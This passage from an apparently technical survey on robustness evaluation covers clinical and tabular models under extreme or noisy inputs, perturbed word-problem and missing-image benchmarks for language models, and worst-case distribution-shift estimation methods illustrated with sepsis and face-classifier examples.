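None of them solved the problem. The LSTM trained with SMOTE still predicted low risk for patients with very high breathing rates, temperatures or systolic pressures. AdaSyn improved the LSTM's response to high systolic pressure but did poorly on other fields. Reweighting helped slightly with low systolic pressure on eICU but made results worse on the equivalent MIMIC-III cases. For lung cancer, both SMOTE and AdaSyn made the perceptron less sensitive to tumour size.

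Balancing the outcomes adds records of patients who died without adding extreme measurements. In MIMIC-III, most measurements cluster near the centre of their range, and patients who died have averages and spreads similar to those of survivors, so interpolating between two ordinary records produces another ordinary record.

Pias and colleagues propose using medical rules to handle obvious emergencies before the model is applied, or detecting records that differ greatly from the training data and passing them to a person. They warn that an overly strict detector would send staff too many cases, and rules for 48-hour series take a lot of work to write. They also object to treating stability as the goal. Researchers often favour models whose predictions change little when the inputs change, but optimising for this could make a model even less responsive to a deteriorating patient.

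### Tabular foundation models under noise and altered scales

Most recent noise tests of tabular foundation models measure stability. These models, of which TabPFN is the best known, are trained in advance on a very large number of tables. A user supplies a new table with labelled rows, and the model predicts the labels of further rows without retraining. TabPFN standardises each column using the mean and standard deviation of the labelled rows, so an error in those rows can affect every prediction.

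In the TabPFN paper's test with 2% of cells multiplied, TabPFN still performed well, while an ordinary neural network's performance dropped. The score was an average over whole datasets. A model that learns to ignore extreme cells will do well on such a test because the extreme cells are errors. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model handles real extreme values correctly, such as a patient's true heart rate of 180.

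A change of scale does little harm if it applies to every row. TabPFN standardises its inputs, so converting a whole column from kilograms to pounds leaves its predictions unchanged. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?* (2026) compared seven versions of TabPFN and TabICL, a similar model. In one set of results, the second version of TabPFN scored 0.730 on unaltered columns and between 0.731 and 0.738 after five transformations, including logarithms and square roots. The uncertainty on each score was about 0.025, so these differences are negligible. Converting only the new rows would be a different test, because the model would standardise values in pounds using the mean and spread of values in kilograms.

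In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) replaced each value with its rank in its column, which keeps the order but discards the distances. Heart rates of 70, 72 and 180 become 1, 2 and 3. Over 24 datasets, accuracy fell by 8.0 percentage points for TabPFNv2 and 10.1 for TabICLv2, both from about 88%. A third model, Mitra, lost only 0.4 points. The confidence intervals for the two large drops are wide, roughly 2 to 15 points and 3 to 19, so the damage probably varied a great deal between datasets. Smoother distortions, such as cubing the values, lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points for all three models, about half the drop for an ordinary neural network fitted to the same distorted tables.

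Biloš and colleagues had predicted the damage to TabICLv2 from how the model works. TabICLv2 averages the internal representations of the labelled rows in each class and assigns a new row to the class with the nearest average, so it depends on distances. Mitra first converts values to quantiles, which makes it nearly immune to a loss of scale. The same step could weaken its response to genuine extremes, because a value above those in every labelled row gets the highest rank however much higher it is. A test that scores models on immunity to scale would not reveal this.

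Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested TabPFN on simulated tables with two useful columns. Its AUC stayed high when they added useless columns up to a total of 512, and when they randomly flipped up to 35% of the labels. AUC measures only how patients rank by risk, which helps explain the label result. If a patient's true risk is p, flipping 35% of the labels changes the apparent risk to 0.35 + 0.3p, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But a patient with a 90% risk now appears to have 62%, and one with a 10% risk appears to have 38%, which would make an alarm set at a fixed level unreliable. Hu and Ghelichi injected no extreme values and left tests on stressed data to future work.

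*GOTabPFN* (2026) reports that strong added noise lowered the accuracy of a TabPFN variant from 98.4% to 95.2%. The dataset has only 62 samples, so this is a difference of two correct answers. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) has a better design, which varies only the noise in a simulated table and keeps everything else fixed. It reports that its own model keeps a substantial advantage over others under many kinds of noise. A model can keep its lead while every model gets worse, so a user would also need the absolute errors.

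The choice of test inputs can determine whether more data appears to help. *When Repeated Measurements Hurt Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gave models either one or 64 noisy readings at each input, with each reading entered as a separate row. In one set of tests with 12 inputs, the extra readings cut the error at those inputs by a factor of at least 35 for every model. The extra readings often made predictions worse at new inputs, which an evaluator who tested only the original inputs would have missed. TabPFN v3.5 did worse at new inputs with 64 readings than with one in most random repetitions in 63 of 114 designs, compared with 6 of 114 for boosted trees.

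For genuine extremes, it matters more whether a model can predict outside the range of the labelled rows. *TabularMath* (2026) tests this with tables produced by exact calculations, so the correct answer is known even where no example exists. When nearly every answer lay above the training range, TabPFN v2.5 still followed the trend. Its median R² (1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than predicting the mean) was 0.76, and no other tabular method stayed above 0. But the share of exactly correct answers fell from 39.5% to 7.8%, and using sixteen times as many rows raised it by only 0.4 percentage points. Following the trend may be enough to raise an alarm for a patient sicker than any in the table, but calculating a drug dose from the same prediction would be much riskier.

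## How are these tests built for language models?

A language model's input is text rather than columns of data, but an evaluator can still change a value, delete one or insert an absurd one. Any of these edits may change the correct answer to a written question or leave the question without one, so the evaluator has to work out a new answer key for each edit.

### One question and its edits

An invented example is the question "A clinic opens 6 boxes of gloves. Each box holds 50 pairs. The nurses use 120 pairs on Monday. How many pairs are left?" The answer is 6 × 50 − 120 = 180.

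| Edit | Change to the text | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| New names | A bakery and its bakers replace the clinic and its nurses | 180 |
| New numbers | 8 boxes of 40 pairs, 150 used | 170 |
| Irrelevant sentence | "Ten of the pairs are a slightly darker blue." | 180 |
| Needed premise deleted | The sentence about 50 pairs goes | Say that the box size is missing |
| Unneeded detail deleted | "On Monday" goes | 180 |
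| Implausible quantity | Each box holds 50,000 pairs | 299,880, with a remark that the box size looks wrong |
| Impossible quantity | The nurses use 1,200 pairs | Point out that there were only 300 |

Deleting "on Monday" is a control, because the question can still be answered without it. A model that calls every shortened question unanswerable will pass the test that removes the box size but fail this one. If the box size appeared only in a photograph of the label, removing the photograph would have the same effect as deleting the sentence.

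### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the first two edits to 100 questions from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. They turned each question into a template. A template for the gloves question would have n boxes of k pairs with u pairs used, the answer nk − u, and the condition that u is no larger than nk. They generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 parallel test sets of 100 questions. They read 10 versions of each template themselves and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

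Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models. Changing the names in the questions affected scores less than changing the numbers. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the new versions. Gemma2-9b-it, a small open model, fell from 87.0% to an average of 79.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%) and o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%. The researchers suggested that some models' training data had included the original questions, and that models imitate familiar solutions instead of reasoning.

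Some of these drops could be luck. If the edits made no difference, the score on the 100 original questions should look like the scores on the 50 edited sets. Gemma's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points across those sets, which puts its original score 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The drop for o1-preview, from 96.0% to 92.7%, is 1.8 standard deviations. The published table also seems to contain copying errors. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version scored 50% and 33% on the originals, but their scores on the new versions are listed as identical to the decimal.

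Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows each question its own difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. They measured this by adding the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question. For the gloves question, 6, 50 and 120 give 4.6, while 12, 75 and 480 give 5.6, though the method of solution is the same. After they adjusted for this total, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Those four may still not be robust, because a small real drop could miss significance with only 100 templates. But the result does show that an edit meant to test reasoning had partly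 tested arithmetic. An evaluator can avoid this by drawing new numbers with the same digit counts as the old ones.

### A sentence that does not matter

The third edit hurt performance far more than the first two. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer, and called the result GSM-NoOp. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

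| Model | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Drops this large are not due to chance, but flawed questions could cause them. Another item asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins if the buyers intend to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The loaves cost $90 and the muffins $30, so the difference is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. That is wrong on a literal reading, but the "if" strongly implies that the donation matters, because people rarely put a condition in a question for no reason. The kiwi question is fairer because a kiwi's size doesn't affect the count.

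Wrong answer keys can explain only part of GPT-4o's drop. Since o1-preview matched the key on 77.4% of the questions, at most about 23% can have a key that a good solver never matches. GPT-4o missed 37%, so it missed at least 14% of the questions despite a sound key, compared with the 5% it missed before the clause was added. At least 9 of its 32 lost points therefore come from the model's own errors. The calculation does not account for ambiguity, because o1-preview may simply have picked the reading used in the key.

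To find out whether the wording or the model is at fault, an evaluator can give people a mixture of edited and unedited questions, with nobody seeing both versions of the same one. If people also start subtracting the donated loaves, the wording is the problem, but if only the model's scores fall, the problem is the model. It also helps to write several irrelevant clauses for each question. If a model answers wrongly with only one of five phrasings of the detail about the darker gloves, that phrasing is probably awkward, while a model that answers wrongly with all five has a more general weakness.

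Any extra text or number might also lower accuracy, even if it doesn't look relevant. Qu and Gomes (2026) built a control for this in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. The original GSM-NoOp questions were never released, so they made their own, with human checks, and paired them with filler versions that have the same length and contain the same numbers in a neutral description. For the gloves, the filler might be "The storeroom is on corridor ten." If accuracy drops more on the distracting version than on the filler version, the difference must come from what the distracting clause seems to mean.

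They also traced Llama-3.3-70B's failures to the stage of its internal processing that selects which operations to perform. Amplifying a small group of attention heads, the components that carry information between words, corrected 51% of the failures without retraining. This identifies the fault in the model well, but it relies on the same answer key, so it cannot show that the wording was fair.

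Neither 2026 study of these word problems tested a frontier model, so the best current models may well count the small kiwis correctly. But there is some evidence that stronger reasoning alone does not prevent distraction. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which adds noise to the inputs of models that use software tools, found that models with extended reasoning were less robust than those without it in most of its scenarios. The reasoning models often made up an explanation for the noise instead of filtering it out.

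### Absurd numbers and contradictions

When a question contains a huge number, the model may choose the wrong steps, or it may choose the right ones and miscalculate. An evaluator can separate these errors by having the model write a short program and running it. When Długosz and colleagues did this, larger numbers no longer predicted significantly more errors. But the numbers they used were only modestly larger than the originals, and they cite work on GSM-Ranges, a version of GSM8K with much larger values, in which the choice of steps often got worse too.

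Scoring only the final number also leaves out part of the correct response, which is to question the input. A model that answers 299,880 pairs without comment has done the arithmetic, but it would probably also miss a misplaced decimal point in a stock order. The evaluator should record separately whether the model got the number right and whether it questioned the input.

Contradictions should be tested in the same way. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) inserted them into medical cases and tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max. In 5 of 40 cases, GPT-5 alone abandoned a judgement it had got right before the edit. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 27%.

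### Deleting what the answer needs

Abstention means declining to answer a question or saying what is missing from it. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have false premises, some concern matters of opinion, and some lack a fact that the answer needs. To make the last kind, they kept the original questions from GSM8K and two science and mathematics benchmarks and added copies with everything before the final question removed. The glove problem would become "How many pairs are left?"

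This deletion is crude, and a model that notices it might still overlook a single missing box size. An automatic rule may also delete text the question doesn't need, leaving it answerable. One easy check is to look for edited questions on which several unrelated models still give the original correct answer. Either the deleted text was not needed, or the models remember the question. A person can usually tell which by reading the edited question.

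The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A model that never answers would have 100% recall, so the benchmark also includes answerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used a version with 8,220 questions, 3,678 of them unanswerable. A model that always abstained would respond correctly to only 45% of these questions.

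A small language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled. If it errs equally often in both directions, a model that abstains 90% of the time would appear to abstain 80% of the time, and one that abstains 10% of the time would appear to abstain 20% of the time. These errors make models look more alike, so they are unlikely to have caused the differences between them, unless the classifier misclassified one model's responses more often than another's because of their style.

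Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even on mathematics. Letting one of them reason longer before answering raised its accuracy on answerable questions and either reduced its abstention or left it unchanged. It often expressed doubt in its written reasoning but not in its final answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models.

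This weakness persisted in 2026. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that seven reasoning models tended to do worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Their non-reasoning counterparts showed the opposite pattern overall, though four of the six pairs accounted for this result. The reasoning models identified the missing information early but kept reasoning for at least as long as they did on answerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) had similarly concluded that such models internally register that a problem has no solution, but their answers don't indicate this.

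It therefore makes sense to score noticing and abstaining separately, as *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) does. A model that never notices the missing information needs a different fix from one that notices it and answers anyway. That study's prompt for judging abstention includes the correct label, which is worth avoiding because it could sway the judge in doubtful cases.

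Some responses fall between answering and abstaining. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes failed abstentions as answers to a different question than the user asked. Without the box size, a model might assume 100 pairs per box and answer 480. If it states the assumption, a nurse can correct it. That response would probably count as an abstention under Kirichenko and colleagues' definition, which includes caveats. If the model just says 480, the nurse can't tell that it made up the box size. Evaluators should decide how to score stated assumptions before they see any results.

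In multiple-choice tests, an evaluator can remove the correct option and leave the question unchanged. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) does this with 194 questions about Arctic science, put to eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models. One version of each question includes the correct answer, and in the other, another wrong answer replaces it. Both versions include an option to abstain. Comparing the two shows whether a model abstains because no option is correct or just abstains often. Each model answers each version three times, which averages out randomness in its responses but not the effects of odd wording in a question.

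### Removing the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from multiple-choice questions from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. Many of these consist of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Each table cell gives the percent accuracy with the image, then without it.

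| Model | All NEJM questions | All JAMA questions | 175 NEJM questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 / 67.6 | 86.6 / 82.9 | 66.3 / 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 65.0 | 84.8 / 74.9 | 67.4 / 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 / 67.0 | 84.8 / 82.7 | 61.7 / 37.7 |

A good JAMA score is weak evidence that a model can read medical images, because models also score highly without the images. Those high scores are not necessarily a fault in the models, since a doctor could often make the diagnosis from a detailed case description too. The result on the 175 questions is more troubling, because 38% is almost six standard errors above the 20% expected from random guessing.

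GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the same 175 questions without images because it usually refused to answer. This is by far the worst result on the journal's answer key, but refusing is correct without the image. The prompt told models to reply only with an option, which discouraged the others from mentioning the missing image. When Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", scores rose by 5 to 8 points. They conclude that models treat "Unknown" as a weak option to rule out. Simple arithmetic supports this, since a guesser who never picks "Unknown" chooses among four options instead of five and scores 25% instead of 20%.

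To test whether models report that an image is missing, an evaluator has to let them answer freely. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about missing images in 20 categories. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions common in benchmark testing, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. When asked repeatedly to diagnose scans and photographs that did not exist, Gemini 3 Pro named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or no diagnosis. Its common answers included melanoma and heart attacks. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore be diagnosed with a serious disease.

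Asadi and colleagues also measured how much accuracy survives without the image. Across six benchmarks, four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This ratio makes no allowance for guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with images would keep 63% of its accuracy by tossing a coin. Subtracting the guessing rate g from both scores corrects for this:

share kept = (accuracy without image − g) / (accuracy with image − g)

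For GPT-5 on the 175 questions, the uncorrected share is 57% and the corrected share is (37.7 − 20) / (66.3 − 20) = 38%. That 38% could come from medical knowledge, memory of published questions, or clues in how examiners write the options.

When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20.0%, the rate expected from guessing. So the useful information was in the original set of options. Memory could still explain the result, because when a question asks only "What is the diagnosis?", a model that had seen it before would have to recognize it from the options. Reordering the options lowered GPT-5's score without images by 5.7 points but raised its score with images by 4.6, a rise that Gu and colleagues attribute partly to chance. Chance may also partly explain the fall, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro's and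 o3's scores fell too.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public part of ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because the model was released a year before ReXVQA, it could not have memorised the held-out questions. It had also never seen an X-ray, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions and answers are written. The same check is possible on any benchmark with a training portion, and a model's score means little as a measure of vision unless it clearly beats the text-only model's score.

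A more common check is to tell the model that there is no image and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored much lower this way than when they left out the image without comment. Evaluators who use the guessing prompt to remove questions that do not need an image will therefore keep some they should discard. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, removes the image without changing the prompt, and in a separate test keeps the image and removes the question. If a model does well on the second test, the options reveal the answer.

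Replacing the image is more informative than removing it. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues substituted an image that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they attributed to reliance on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that had only memorised the original answers would have scored close to zero, so GPT-5 must have used the new image in about half of the cases. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may also have been harder to read. Substituting a different image of the original disease would show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar images alone. Asking clinicians to answer the 175 questions without images would be just as useful. A score near 38% would point to medical knowledge in the options, while a score near 20% would point to clues that only the models are using.

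## How can the most damaging plausible shift be found?

Instead of choosing one shift and measuring its effect, an evaluator can state which shifts are plausible and have a computer search them for the one that hurts the model most. The distributions that the evaluator counts as plausible form a robustness set, written here as Q. The worst-case risk of a fixed model is its highest expected loss over that set:

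R(Q) = max L(q), over all distributions q in Q

If the target distribution belongs to Q, the model's loss there cannot exceed the worst-case risk R(Q), even if nobody knows which member of Q is the target. The worst-case risk depends largely on the choice of Q, because adding distributions to the set can raise it but never lower it. At the first hospital, it is 9.2% if Q contains only the source distribution and 100% if Q contains every possible mixture of the existing patients, because one of those mixtures consists entirely of patients on whom the model errs.

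### The worst-off share of patients

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) describes a method that searches for the subpopulation of a given size with the highest average loss. The evaluator specifies that size as a share of the population and provides lists of fixed and changeable variables. The method can use only the listed variables to select records, and it must select the same share of records at every value of the fixed ones.

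Suppose the evaluator fixes disease status at the first hospital, lets test ordering change and sets the share at 20%. The method then has to select 20 of the 100 sick patients and 180 of the 900 healthy ones. Among the sick, the model errs most on the 20 who were not tested, and among the healthy, on the 180 who were tested, so the method selects these two groups. The model makes 12 + 36 = 48 errors on these 200 patients, an error rate of 24%. They are also the patients of the third hospital described earlier.

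The subpopulation's share limits the importance weights. Within a disease group, a subpopulation of 20% can make one kind of patient at most five times as common, and a subpopulation of 50% at most twice as common.

| Share | Largest weight | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 80% | 20% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 2 | 60% | 40% | 12.9% |
| 33% | 3 | 40% | 60% | 16.6% |
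| 20% | 5 | 0% | 100% | 24.0% |

The set includes the second hospital, which tests 40% of its sick patients, once it allows the share to fall to a third. The actual error rate there is 11.2%, well below the worst case of 16.6%, because the set also allows testing of healthy patients to triple, and that testing did not change at the second hospital.

Fixing disease status separates a change in testing from a change in the patients. With a share of 10%, the worst-case error is still 24% if disease status is fixed. If disease status can change, the error rises to 28%, but the proportion of sick patients also doubles. Subbaswamy and colleagues found a similar effect with a real diagnostic model. The worst 60% of patients had a very different age distribution from the whole sample when all the inputs could vary, but the same distribution when only test orders could vary.

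The method also selects patients by the average loss for similar patients, not by whether the model erred on each one. If it selected patients by individual errors, the worst 20% at the first hospital would include all 92 errors and have an error rate of 46%, but no testing policy could produce that group.

### Estimating the worst-case risk

With only four kinds of patient, an evaluator can find the worst share by hand. With ages, medical histories and dozens of other variables, most combinations occur once or never, so the average loss for each has to come from a model. For a share s, the worst-case risk is

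R = average over records of [ c(z) + max(m(w, z) − c(z), 0) / s ]

Here z stands for the fixed variables, w for the changeable ones, m(w, z) for the expected loss on a record with those values, and c(z) for the cut-off between the worst share and the rest. At a 50% share, the cut-off for the sick is 10%. The untested fifth of them exceed it by 50 percentage points, so the worst-case error among the sick is 10% + 0.2 × 50% / 0.5 = 30%.

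Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate R in four steps:

1. Divide the test records into several parts.
2. For each part, use the other parts to fit one model that predicts the loss m and another that predicts the cut-off c.
3. Mark the records in the part whose predicted loss is above the cut-off.
4. Put the predictions into the formula, then add the average amount by which the marked records' actual losses exceed their predicted ones.

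Without the correction in the fourth step, the models' errors would directly affect the estimate, because flexible models learn slowly and tend to smooth over sharp differences. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, if both models are accurate enough, the corrected estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records. The proof also gives confidence intervals.

The worst case is still hard to estimate for small shares of the data, because the estimate depends on few records and a model that smooths over a small, badly served group will understate the harm. Reweighting also cannot account for events absent from the data, so an emergency department's records cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care.

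### Test ordering and sepsis

Their experiment used models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The records covered 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, Hospital A, where 2.1% of patients had sepsis. They held demographics and disease status fixed, let test ordering vary, and estimated worst-case accuracy on 10,000 held-out patients.

Hospital B provided a check on one of these estimates. It had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at Hospital A. In the worst-case subpopulations, the testing rate reached 23% at a share of 39%. The model's accuracy at Hospital B was roughly equal to the worst-case estimate for that share and well within its 95% confidence interval.

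This is encouraging but limited evidence. The 39% figure was chosen using Hospital B's testing rate, which an evaluator would not have for a hospital that has yet to be chosen. Accuracy at most real hospitals should also be higher than the worst case, so a close match means either that Hospital B ordered tests in almost the most harmful way possible at that rate, or that errors in the estimate happened to cancel. Results from one hospital are not enough to tell which.

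Accuracy is also a poor measure here. Disease status is fixed, so about 2.1% of every subpopulation has sepsis, and a model that never diagnosed it would be about 97.9% accurate in all of them. The worst-case search is therefore mostly a search for false alarms. If the loss gave more weight to missed cases, a different testing policy could turn out to be the most dangerous.

Subbaswamy and colleagues used the same curves to compare models. A second model, trained to be stable when test ordering changes, was significantly more accurate than the ordinary one only at shares of 10% or less. The ordinary model beat qSOFA, a simple score used to spot deteriorating patients, at every share, even though the subpopulations were the ones on which the ordinary model did worst. Its accuracy fell as the link between having sepsis and being tested weakened, so the team concluded that it would do worse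 in hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. However, doubling the testing rate reduced accuracy only slightly.

### Changing the log-odds of testing

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, replace the share with an explicit change to a mechanism, meaning the way one variable arises from others. Doctors' decisions about whom to test are a mechanism. If the log-odds of testing a patient with disease status y are η(y), the shifted probability is

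q(tested | y) = σ(η(y) + δ(y))

where σ again turns log-odds into a probability. The robustness set contains every distribution that results from letting δ vary within a chosen bound, with all other mechanisms unchanged. The method also covers continuous variables whose distributions belong to a standard family, such as a bell curve with a shifting mean, and can shift several mechanisms at once.

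At the first hospital, the log-odds of testing are 1.39 for the sick (80% tested) and −1.39 for the healthy (20% tested). Suppose each can move by at most 1. The most harmful change lowers testing among the sick and raises it among the healthy:

- Sick: σ(1.39 − 1) = 59.5% tested, with an error rate of 0.595 × 10% + 0.405 × 60% = 30.2%.
- Healthy: σ(−1.39 + 1) = 40.5% tested, with an error rate of 0.405 × 20% + 0.595 × 5% = 11.1%.

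The overall error rate is about 13.0%. An evaluator can compute it from the existing records with the density ratio, which is the importance weight for this kind of shift:

w(o, y) = exp(δ(y) · o) · (1 + exp η(y)) / (1 + exp(η(y) + δ(y)))

where o is 1 for a tested patient and 0 for an untested one. Untested sick patients and tested healthy ones get weight 2.02, and everyone else gets 0.74. A finite δ never makes a probability exactly 0 or 1, so the shifted distribution contains the same kinds of record as the source and the weights stay finite.

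### Turning the search into a quadratic program

With two parameters, an evaluator could try many values of δ. With dozens, the reweighted loss can have many separate peaks, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the highest one in general. The weights can also make the estimates very noisy. In one example, Thams and colleagues shift the mean of a bell curve by two standard deviations, and the reweighted estimate has about 11 times the variance of the approximation they propose.

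Their approximation follows the loss along its slope and curvature at the source distribution:

L(δ) ≈ L(0) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g holds the slopes and H the curvatures. Thams and colleagues prove that both are averages of covariances in the source data, so the evaluator can estimate them without any density ratio. For the testing example, the entries for each disease group reduce to

g(y) = P(y) · p(1 − p) · (e₁ − e₀)

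H(y) = g(y) · (1 − 2p)

where p is the group's testing rate, e₁ its error rate when tested and e₀ its error rate when untested. The slope is −0.0080 for the sick and 0.0216 for the healthy, and the curvatures are 0.0048 and 0.0130. Moving the sick by −1 and the healthy by +1 gives

0.092 + 0.0080 + 0.0216 + ½ (0.0048 + 0.0130) = 0.1305

or 13.05%, almost the same as the exact figure.

The search then becomes a quadratic program, which maximises the approximation while keeping the length of δ at or below a bound λ. The quadratic may still curve upwards in some directions, but specialised algorithms can find its true maximum under a single bound of this kind in reasonable time. Because the bound applies to δ as a whole, a larger shift in one parameter leaves less room for shifts in the others. With λ = 1, the worst-case error in the hospital example falls to 12.1%, and most of the shift comes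 from testing more healthy patients. The separate limits used above are easy to handle only because the two disease groups do not interact, so each can be maximised alone.

For a uniform shift in one mechanism, Thams and colleagues bound the error of the approximation by

½ · K · ‖δ‖²

where K is the largest change in curvature on the way from the source to the shifted distribution. Applied to each disease group in turn, the bound permits an error of about 0.46 percentage points in the example, while the actual error is 0.06. Its practical use is limited, because K depends on curvatures under the shifted distributions, which the evaluator can learn only by reweighting. But it does show when to distrust the approximation: when the shift is large, or when the way losses vary with the shifted variable changes a great deal along the way.

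### Which set is plausible?

The worst case is 24% with a 20% share and 13.0% with the log-odds bound. Thams and colleagues object that the 24% figure describes a hospital that could hardly exist, because a 20% share allows doctors to test every healthy patient and no sick ones. In their own simulated example, where doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy, testing all of the healthy and none of the sick is the worst case for every share below 27%.

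However, the gap between the two figures comes mostly from the size of the sets. A share of 50% would have given 12.9%, with nearly the same testing rates as the log-odds bound of 1. The stronger part of the objection is that a share gives the evaluator only one number to adjust. Adjusting it can make the same kind of shift milder but can't rule out that kind of shift, as a parametric set can.

Thams and colleagues demonstrate this with their simulated model, which is 75% accurate before any shift. With no limit on δ, the worst case is a policy of testing only the healthy, which lowers accuracy to 16%. When they limit how far testing of the sick can move relative to testing of the healthy, the worst case is a policy of testing nobody, which lowers accuracy to 50%. When they require the log-odds of testing to move equally in both groups and the overall testing rate to fall by no more than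 20 percentage points, the worst-case accuracy is 69%. They suggest showing each result to experts in the field and narrowing the set of allowed shifts until the worst one looks realistic.

People using that procedure may find a shift less realistic when it makes their model look bad. Having the experts judge the testing rates before they see the accuracy would reduce this risk.

Even among uniform shifts, a search for the highest overall error can also miss the one that harms sick patients most. If the log-odds of testing at the first hospital move equally for everyone, by at most 1, overall error is highest, at 11.4%, when doctors test more, but error among the sick then falls from 20% to 14%. When doctors test less, overall error drops to 8.7%, but error among the sick rises to 30%. If errors on sick patients are weighted ten times as heavily as errors on healthy patients, the search selects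 the reduction in testing instead.

The bound can also be wrong. At the second hospital, testing of the sick falls from 80% to 40%, which changes their log-odds of being tested by −1.79, so a bound of 1 excludes this hospital. Its overall error of 11.2% happens to be below the 13.0% worst case for that bound, but its error among the sick is 40%, compared with 30.2% in that worst case. Widening the bound to 1.79 raises the worst case to 16.6%, the same as with a share of one third.

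An evaluator can also choose the wrong mechanism to shift. If doctors decide whom to test by age as well as illness, shifting testing given illness alone will also change the ages of the patients. Thams and colleagues point out that the calculation still works, but the result no longer describes a real change in testing policy. They also warn that a set of shifts that leaves out an important real change gives false confidence. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) allows for uncertainty about the mechanism by treating a class of causal models as the plausible test distributions. It applies this to bandit policies, which are rules for choosing between actions with uncertain rewards.

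Sometimes the missing bound cannot be estimated from the data. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies linear predictors whose inputs may shift in directions that never varied in the training data. Once the unseen shift is strong enough, the worst-case risk of every predictor the paper considers grows in proportion to the shift's strength. The risk grows more slowly for the paper's most robust predictor because it avoids relying on the unseen directions.

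### A search with 31 parameters

Thams and colleagues tested their search on a classifier that labels faces as male or female. They generated the faces with a model trained on photographs of celebrities, controlling attributes such as age, baldness, lipstick and glasses. Because the faces were synthetic, they could generate new ones under any shift the search found and measure the classifier's true accuracy on them. The shift had 31 parameters, one for the log-odds of each attribute under each combination of values of the attributes it depends on.

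With λ = 2, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.4% on average over 100 simulated validation sets. In a typical case, the search made baldness more common among older women (from 4.7% to 10.9%) and less common among young men (from 37.8% to 21.4%), which suggests that the classifier relied on baldness to recognise men. None of 400 random shifts of the same size did as much damage.

They compared this with a search that maximised the reweighted loss directly:

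| Bound λ | Quadratic search: true accuracy | Quadratic prediction | Reweighted prediction for the same shift | Reweighted search: true accuracy | Reweighted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

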